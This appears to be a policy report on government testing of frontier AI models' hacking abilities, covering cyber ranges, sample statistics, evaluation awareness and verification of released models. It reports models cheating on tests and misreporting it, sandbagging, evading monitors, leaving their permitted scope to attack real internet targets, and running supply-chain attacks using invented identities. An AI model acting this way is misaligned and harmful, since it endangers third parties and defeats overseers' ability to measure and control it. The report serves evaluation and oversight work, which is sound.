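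The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to find a way in, and the evaluators explicitly tell it to attack. Software called a scaffold connects the model to a computer from which it can attack. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. Evaluators call a model working in this loop an agent. Virtual machines, software imitations of computers, separate the agent from the institute's other systems.

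Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that such an attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

UK AISI made ten attempts with Mythos Preview. The model took over the entire network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, just over half of the 32.

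Some steps are harder than others, though, and if a model gets stuck on one, evaluators can't see how it would do on the later ones. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that includes operational technology (the equipment that controls industrial machinery), because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. The evaluators therefore learned little about its ability to attack the industrial part. On The Last Ones, the model was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects that a larger token budget would have raised its score.

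Within weeks, UK AISI had better results. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, so the first published score was for a weaker version than the one they received. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 later came close to completing The Last Ones on average, and by then the range was no longer much use for telling the best models apart.

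The Decoder also reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on this range, roughly seven months behind the leading closed models. Government tests of closed models may therefore give some warning of the hacking ability that anyone will later be able to download. UK AISI cautions that its measurements of this gap do not predict whether open models will match the closed models' more recent jumps.

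### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an observed success rate of 30%. Its true rate, the one that evaluators would see after many thousands of attempts, could be quite different. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval. For *x* successes in *n* attempts, it contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

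The right-hand side is roughly the largest gap that chance would produce in 95% of such experiments. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a true rate of 60% is just within the limit, because the gap is 0.300 and the right-hand side is 0.304. A true rate of 61% is too high, because the gap is 0.310 and the right-hand side is 0.302. The same calculation for rates below 30% gives a lower limit of about 11%.

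| Range | Model | Complete solves | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
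| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 attempts in the table because, according to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Leaving that run out seems fair. Counting it as a failure would give an interval of 65% to 99%.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on The Last Ones and the older one three times, but their uncertainty intervals overlap a great deal. If the two were equally able, chance would still split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and this is better evidence of an improvement.

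Whether ten attempts are enough to decide if a model crosses a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" describes what a model can do and mentions no success rate. Under that wording, one clean success on a suitable task is enough, so 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 would both count. If a threshold required success in at least half of all attempts, neither result would show whether the model met it, because 50% lies inside both intervals. The 12 successes on Zero Energy would be enough to settle it for that range. The American threshold is classified, so outsiders don't know whether it specifies a success rate.

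Evaluators need far more than 10 attempts to show that a model rarely succeeds at a task. If it fails all 10, the Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches up to about 28%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take 73 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% would take 381.

Time probably limits sample sizes more than money does. A hundred full-budget attempts at $85 each would cost $8,500, which even CAISI could afford, and 30 successes in 100 would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so 12 such runs in sequence would have taken almost eight days. UK AISI had four days, so it must have run several at once. Staff also need time to read the transcripts.

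The Wilson interval covers only the variation between attempts on the same network. A model might do much better or worse on a network with different weaknesses, and more runs on The Last Ones, a single network, would not remove that uncertainty. UK AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, so it did not use them to estimate time horizons.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones range lacks the security staff and much of the defensive software that companies often have, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview, in the April test, could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

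The institute built Zero Energy to be harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. According to Help Net Security, the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range. The range has separate systems of accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research parts of the fictional company. It also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine).

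The more important change is that the builders of Zero Energy did not build in a route to the goal. Evaluators know that a path exists on The Last Ones, but they could not be sure that Zero Energy had one until a model found it. If every model had failed, evaluators could not have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network was secure. The Astra models' successes showed that a path existed. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

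The models also completed the task cheaply. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy still has no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network and responds to intrusions. In a real company, such a team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models may have used flaws that those updates would have fixed.

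Other omissions probably made the attack harder. The fictional company has no real users to deceive and no neglected old servers, both of which are common ways into a real network. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage their accounts, and this could have made the attack easier or harder. A real attack would therefore not necessarily be harder than the test. The test had no defenders, so a bank with a good security team might well stop GPT-6.2 Astra, but a small firm with old servers and nobody monitoring its network may be no harder to attack than the simulated company.

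UK AISI plans to strengthen the range's network isolation and to test models from starting positions outside and inside the network. Starting outside would test how well a model can get in, which the existing results hardly show. After the Mythos Preview test, it also said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Realism against containment

The internet is the most realistic network for a hacking test, and until July 2026 UK AISI routinely let agents use it. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access might underestimate what a model would do for a criminal.

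AISI's *Incident Report* describes the 19 unauthorised actions that followed. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. Agents went beyond the task in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to support it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

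Internet access also made the experiment a less reliable measurement. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. A success in one of those later runs might therefore have depended partly on an earlier run. A Wilson interval around 9 of 43 would not be valid, because the formula assumes independent attempts.

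The behaviour began on 25 July. UK AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, and discovered the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The institute stopped every run within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when they had the correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet.

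The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was most surprised by the lack of network sandboxing (technical limits on what the agents could reach). Since the developers' cyber classifiers were also off, he was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets. UK AISI says such settings were common in frontier evaluations, but admits it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

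Willison's argument is stronger. UK AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but evaluators can provide tools without allowing access to the rest of the internet. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it is now adding them to its cyber ranges, along with live monitoring that can block an action.

The main drawback of isolating a model from the internet is that its failures become harder to interpret. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This hardly matters for the two Astra models, which succeeded anyway, but GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacked something it could have looked up. Evaluators who want to clear a model would have to provide a large offline library of tools and documentation, or accept that uncertainty.

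Evaluators can also simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra before its release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the test ran in a sandbox without internet access and that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The model then proposed an attack on targets outside the assignment, wrote malicious code for a piece of third-party software, and used false identities to win a reviewer's approval. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

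Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model carried such an attack through to the end. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article does not give the number of runs, but the smallest equal number that yields both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

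These percentages are not comparable with scores on a cyber range. The evaluators had not asked for the attack, so the figures combine how often a model chose to attack with how often it succeeded. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried. The wording of the test probably matters a lot too. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A reply of "no" might have produced a much lower figure. However, even when new instructions from UK AISI limited the task to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

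The simulation protected real people by replacing them with simulated ones, so the success rate depends partly on how careful the evaluators made the simulated reviewer. That reviewer could be fooled, whereas a real maintainer rejected the malicious code in July. UK AISI regards the model's possible awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. The signs that reveal a test are hard to remove. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

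## What can make a test understate or overstate what a model can do?

A hacking test understates or overstates a model's ability when the model fails or succeeds for reasons other than its level of skill. Evaluators can detect most of these errors. Some checks need only time and money, but others need access that developers rarely give.

### Token budgets that are too small

UK AISI has measured how much the token budget matters. Its *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours on AISI's self-contained hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

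The 14-hour figure is rough. In May the longest task in the suite took a human expert 12 hours, so the estimate is probably longer than any task the models did. AISI also wrote in May that without the lower cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Its July method uses a penalised fit, which still produces an estimate when a model hardly ever fails, but that estimate depends partly on the statistical technique.

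Better evidence comes from the simulated company network The Last Ones, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen models complete some of the steps, but never the whole attack. Small budgets limit models most on long tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a human would need, *t*, roughly as *t*^0.7 to *t*^1. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

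Evaluators can check whether the token budget is limiting a model's score by raising the budget until the score stops rising. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, raised the budget on their own private tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the last doubling still raised the score, the score is a lower limit on the model's ability.

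This check needs no deeper access than the basic test and is fairly cheap. Runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Irregular also suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this figure falls at first, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Its lowest point is a sensible guide to what an ordinary criminal could afford, but a government determined to break into one network may spend far more.

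### Weak tools, and safeguards left on

A larger budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. Both UK AISI and Irregular had to add software that compresses the record of a long run to fit within the amount of text a model can process at once. They could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how limited elicitation can make a reassuring result less reliable. Meta gave its coding model only a Bash shell and a Python shell, found that it did no better on hacking tasks than other open models, and rated the risk "moderate". The report lists these basic tools as a limitation and adds that a more comprehensive test would include malicious fine-tuning to bring out offensive skills. Meta had the weights and could have done this, but left it for future reports. The comparison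 therefore holds for the set-up Meta tested, and an attacker who fine-tuned the model might make it better at hacking.

Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by trying a second scaffold, ideally the developer's own, and by fine-tuning the model on solved tasks. They can also read the transcripts of failed runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. Both count as failures in the score, although neither shows that the model lacked the skill.

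Refusals can remain even after a developer turns off its classifiers, because refusal training changes the model itself. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore need a version with less refusal training, and should run the same tasks on that version and the original. If the scores differ and the transcripts contain refusals, the safeguards cause at least part of the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

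A model shows evaluation awareness when it can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed developer did better than that developer's older ones.

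One of the 13 sets of test tasks was Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges, so Li and colleagues' study is the closest 2026 measurement for hacking tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged Cybench transcripts, it answered "evaluation" 60% of the time with one wording of the question and at least 95% of the time with another. High recognition is unsurprising because a capture-the-flag task is openly an exercise. The researchers asked the models directly, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it.

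The best-known figure on unprompted recognition comes from a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They studied an experimental training run, part of the development of OpenAI's o3, that rewarded the model for solving tasks. During the run, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) rose from 2% to 20.6%.

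That figure does not apply to hacking tests. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI explained that the increase was only on alignment tests. On tests of ability, which were hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero throughout. However, models did show more of a broader habit on both kinds of test, reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor them, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results again concern the model's conduct rather than its skill.

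A model may deliberately do worse than it can in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that a model might do this because a high score in a field like hacking could lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal. In a similar experiment in OpenAI's follow-up, researchers gave o3 a question-answering test and let it learn that a high score would block its deployment. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at the end of the experimental run. The set-up was artificial because the researchers supplied the incentive. Still, designation under Executive Order 14409 could have similar consequences for a model, and later models may learn about the order from their training data.

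Reading a model's reasoning can catch sandbagging if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI stresses that this happened largely because testers had instructed the model to hide, and says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The result shows that reasoning with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that Astra didn't sandbag, though it doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative.

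Evaluators with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text, can find signs of test awareness that the text doesn't show. Anthropic found such signs in 6.5% of cases when it examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, but the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators who have reason to suspect sandbagging to get this access by default, along with access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with reduced safeguards. Apollo tests models for a living, so it stands to gain from better access, and its argument is about loss of control over AI systems, not hacking. The Mythos Preview figures, however, come from the developer's own analysis.

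Even a good measurement of evaluation awareness covers only part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated. A developer that reports one low figure may have measured the wrong kind of awareness.

Fine-tuning avoids some of these problems because evaluators can train the model to do its best on hacking tasks without knowing what it believes about the test. If the score jumps after training, the model may have been sandbagging or the scaffold may have been poor. If the score stays the same, sandbagging is less likely, though the training may have been too weak to change anything.

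### Known answers and faulty scoring

A model may already know the answer to a task because the task or its solution was in its training data. CAISI distinguishes this from a model finding the answer during the test, which can happen even with tasks published after training ended. In December 2025, CAISI described searching its old test records for such cases. On Cybench's 40 tasks, it found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 had. Agents had also found one answer in a configuration file they could access.

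Private tasks protect against both problems, as long as they stay private. An evaluator who uses a developer's interface sends every task to the developer's servers, so their agreement should state how long the developer may keep the text and whether it may train on it. Restricting internet access helps stop models from finding answers during the test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says CAISI was moving to cyber tests in which agents could use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites. UK AISI still allowed open internet access in some tests seven months later, when its agents attacked real targets.

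Automatic scoring creates another kind of false success. In CVE-Bench, a set of tasks built on known software flaws, the model has to exploit a particular flaw to cause a visible effect, such as making a server stop responding. The scorer checks only for the effect. CAISI found that GPT-4o had knocked one server offline by flooding it with random data, which requires no understanding of the flaw. Several other models got credit through similar loopholes.

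CAISI has since required models to use the specified flaw, and counts other routes as failures. It also relaxed a ban on looking up any further information, because human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. The old rules could therefore make a score too high or too low.

### Cheating

Cheating goes further than using an accidental loophole because the model breaks the task's rules or leaves its permitted scope, though it need not intend to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models in an analysis of its capture-the-flag tests tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task or probing the testing software for the answer.

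The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates of attempted cheating may be higher, because UK AISI used another AI model to search the records and that model may have missed some attempts. But an attempt inflates a score only if it works and nobody notices. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, so even if every attempt had worked unnoticed, they would have added at most 14 percentage points to its success rate. UK AISI says it reviewed transcripts manually and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its published results.

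Asking a model afterwards what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript, because models did not reliably report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI could read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview in these hacking tests, but lacked full access to that of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its access varies even between models from the same developer.

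### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. This was not a government cyber test, since METR is a private non-profit and it tested the model on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the set-up as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon.

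METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
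- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

The lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the estimates robust.

The estimates differ so much because cheating affected some of the most informative long tasks. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of these tasks, so almost no data constrained the curve for long tasks. The second interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

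Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated also makes an assumption about what it would have done if it had not cheated. Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes false. Discarding them assumes that they would have gone like the honest runs, which is doubtful if models cheat more when they are stuck. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. The usual rule, counting them as failures, seems the best of the three for stating what a model has demonstrated, but a poor basis for claiming that it can do no more.

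A government hacking test would face a further difficulty, because breaking into the testing software can take hacking skill, and a real attacker has no rules to follow. Evaluators would have to ask whether the same move could work outside the test. The faulty router on UK AISI's Zero Energy range is a borderline case, since real companies misconfigure their routers too. Reading the test's answer from a file would not work elsewhere, because a real company's network has no such file.

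OpenAI gave METR good access: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. But METR's own measurement failed, so it relied partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published text, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

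### Which checks fit into 30 days

The last column of this table gives estimates of which checks fit within the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409. The order does not specify which checks evaluators should run, so the estimates are based on the costs and methods above.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Access it needs | Feasible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read full transcripts | Cheating, faulty scoring, refusals, broken tools | Records of the evaluator's own runs, ideally with raw reasoning | Yes, with software to sort them |
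| Use private tasks | Answers known from training or found online | Any version the evaluator can query | Yes, if the tasks already exist |
| Compare with human times | Wrongly rated tasks, suspicious patterns of failure | None beyond the basic test | Yes, if experts did the timing beforehand |
| Raise the token budget | Scores cut off too early | High usage limits | Yes |
| Compare versions with and without safeguards | Refusals counted as inability | A version with reduced safeguards | Yes |
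| Fine-tune the model | Weak elicitation, sandbagging | A fine-tuning service or the weights | Perhaps, on a small scale |
| Examine activations | Unspoken awareness of the test | The weights or special tools from the developer | Only if the developer has the tools ready |

Evaluators can build tasks and time human experts before the 30 days start, because neither requires the model. They have to start early, because a range like Zero Energy takes months to build. Human times are only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, but they help evaluators spot odd results. If a model solves tasks that take an expert eight hours but fails many that take ten minutes, evaluators should check for refusals, broken tools or sandbagging before trusting the score.

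Raising the budget mostly means running many attempts in parallel. At $10 each, 475 runs would cost about $4,750, though newer models may cost more. Reading the transcripts takes more labour. If each takes half an hour, one person would need about six weeks to read all 475. CAISI therefore uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs and has people check what they flag. CAISI found the AI reviewers much more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. Staff would still have to read some unflagged runs, since the AI reviewers can miss things.

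Fine-tuning is harder to fit into thirty days because evaluators need training material, a developer willing to offer fine-tuning, and time to repeat the tests afterwards. They might manage one modest attempt, but hardly a serious search for the model's best performance.

Evaluators may also get much less than 30 days. UK AISI had four days for GPT-6.2 Astra, and it warns that pressure to work quickly may prevent the verification needed for a high-confidence result. Of the checks listed, only reading transcripts can continue after access to the model ends, and only if the agreement lets evaluators keep the records. Fine-tuning and testing with larger budgets require access to the model, and these checks matter most when a government wants to say that a model is not dangerous.

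## Was the tested model the released one, and what can cloud providers show?

Customers may get a model with different weights, instructions or safeguards from the one government evaluators tested, and outsiders usually learn of such changes only if the developer announces them. Cloud companies could supply some independent evidence, because developers run and sell many of their models on these companies' machines.

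### From test to release

Suppose that government evaluators test a new model in the first week of March. One team measures its hacking ability with the safeguards off, and another tries to get past the safeguards planned for launch. The developer keeps working on the product and releases it on 20 March. Each later change affects the two findings differently:

| Change after the test | Finding on hacking ability | Finding on safeguards |
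|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Stops applying until someone repeats the test | Stops applying, because refusals may have changed |
| The developer compresses the weights to cut running costs | Probably still applies, though the model may be slightly weaker | Needs a quick retest |
| The developer rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation | Mostly still applies | May stop applying |
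| The product gets better tools, such as a place to run code | May be too low | May stop applying |
| The developer replaces a classifier | Still applies to the underlying model | Stops applying |
| Cloud companies start selling the model | Applies wherever the same weights run | Applies only where the same safeguards run |

Further training after the test is the most serious change, because training on programming tasks until launch can unintentionally add hacking skill. Users can receive a later checkpoint than the one tested, as happened with Mythos Preview.

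Compression usually matters less. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Llama model from Meta. The 4-bit version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test and the 16-bit version 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

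Reducing safeguards for a test can make it harder to verify that the tested model is the released one. Switching off the classifiers leaves the weights unchanged, but training the model to refuse less changes them. After such training, a simple comparison of the tested and released files would always fail, even if the developer is honest. Evaluators would need a record of how the developer made one version from the other, or time to run some of the same tasks on both.

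Product names and models also don't always match one to one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A finding on the model's hacking ability therefore applies to both products, though their users can do very different things with them. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. An evaluator who ignored those notices could score a mixture of two models.

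### Comparing answers before and after release

Evaluators can look for changes without the developer's help by comparing the model's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out the problem for customers who suspect that a provider has put a different model behind the advertised name. The same approach works for a government test. Given a prompt *x*, a model produces each possible answer *y* with some probability, and the evaluator wants to know whether

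P_released(y | x) = P_tested(y | x)

The evaluator can't see these probabilities directly and has to estimate them from many answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the amount of text the model has to generate by using answers that are one token long. For example, when a user asks for a random number, a language model picks some numbers more often than others, and which numbers it picks most often varies between models.

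Suppose the tested model answers "7" 30% of the time and the released one does so 25% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 1,250 answers from each model. Those answers use far fewer tokens than one attempt on a cyber range.

Such comparisons have found discrepancies. Gao and colleagues audited services that offered Meta's open Llama models and found that a third deviated from the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough*. The auditors could download the genuine weights for comparison, but evaluators of a closed model have to collect the reference answers themselves while they have access.

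A match is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. A little extra training on software exploits might improve a model's hacking ability and barely affect the numbers it tends to pick. A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit's questions and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes. A mismatch is hard to interpret too, because a new system prompt or harmless differences between machines can change the answers. The comparison is still worth making because it costs almost nothing and a mismatch gives evaluators a specific reason to ask the developer what changed.

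### Hashes, serving records and attestation

The fingerprint of a model's weights is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer can give evaluators the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights.

A matching hash covers only the weights, and it does not show that the server answering customers has loaded them. Harmless compression changes the hash as completely as a month of training does, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

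Developers could avoid some of this by hashing each component separately. If the evaluators held one hash for the weights, one for the system prompt and one for each classifier, they could tell which part had changed and which findings to recheck. Microsoft's cloud already offers something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

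Signed serving records cover what happened after launch. For each request, or for each hour, the server records the time, the settings and the hashes of the components in use, then signs the entry with a secret key. An inspector can check this log against the hashes from the test. If the server sends each entry to an outside party straight away, the developer can't quietly rewrite the log later. But the signature proves only who made the entry. A developer that controls both the server and the key can sign a false entry, so the records are poor evidence that an entry was true when it was signed.

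Attestation is meant to close that gap by having hardware produce the record. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs a report containing all the hashes. An outside party sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so no one can pass off an old report as new. That party then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

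Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a way of using attestation to link a test to the model that customers later use:

1. The evaluator and the developer each check the enclave's report. The evaluator then sends in the test, and the developer sends in the weights, both encrypted.
2. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties the three hashes to the score.
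3. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
4. After release, a second enclave serves the model. It hashes the weights it has received, compares the result with the log and stops if they differ.
5. Each answer can carry a signed statement linking it to the tested weights and their score.

The design also covers altered weights, because an enclave can compress the original model and sign a statement that the compressed model was made from the original, identifying both by hash. Schnabl and colleagues note that the same preparation step could cover fine-tuning. If so, an enclave could also certify that a version with reduced refusals came from the weights the developer plans to sell, though nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

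The Cambridge prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) outside an enclave. Each token cost about 48 times as much. At that speed, generating the 2.5 million tokens that UK AISI budgets for a single easy task would take about 16 days. Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, and Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, the main manufacturer, report a slowdown of less than 5%.

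Attestation therefore has more important limits than speed. A valid report shows which software is running but not whether that software is trustworthy, so someone has to read the code. Outsiders must also be able to rebuild the program from its source and get the same hash. Otherwise they learn only that the enclave is running some fixed program. The lowest layers are closed, so everyone has to trust the chip manufacturer about them. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Finally, a report covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could serve the tested model from attested machines and a different one from the rest, unless every customer's software required a valid report.

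### Trials with government evaluators

Government evaluators have taken part in two published trials of enclaves. In 2024, UK AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute) worked on one with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing confidential data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a Claude model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA services checked its attestation.

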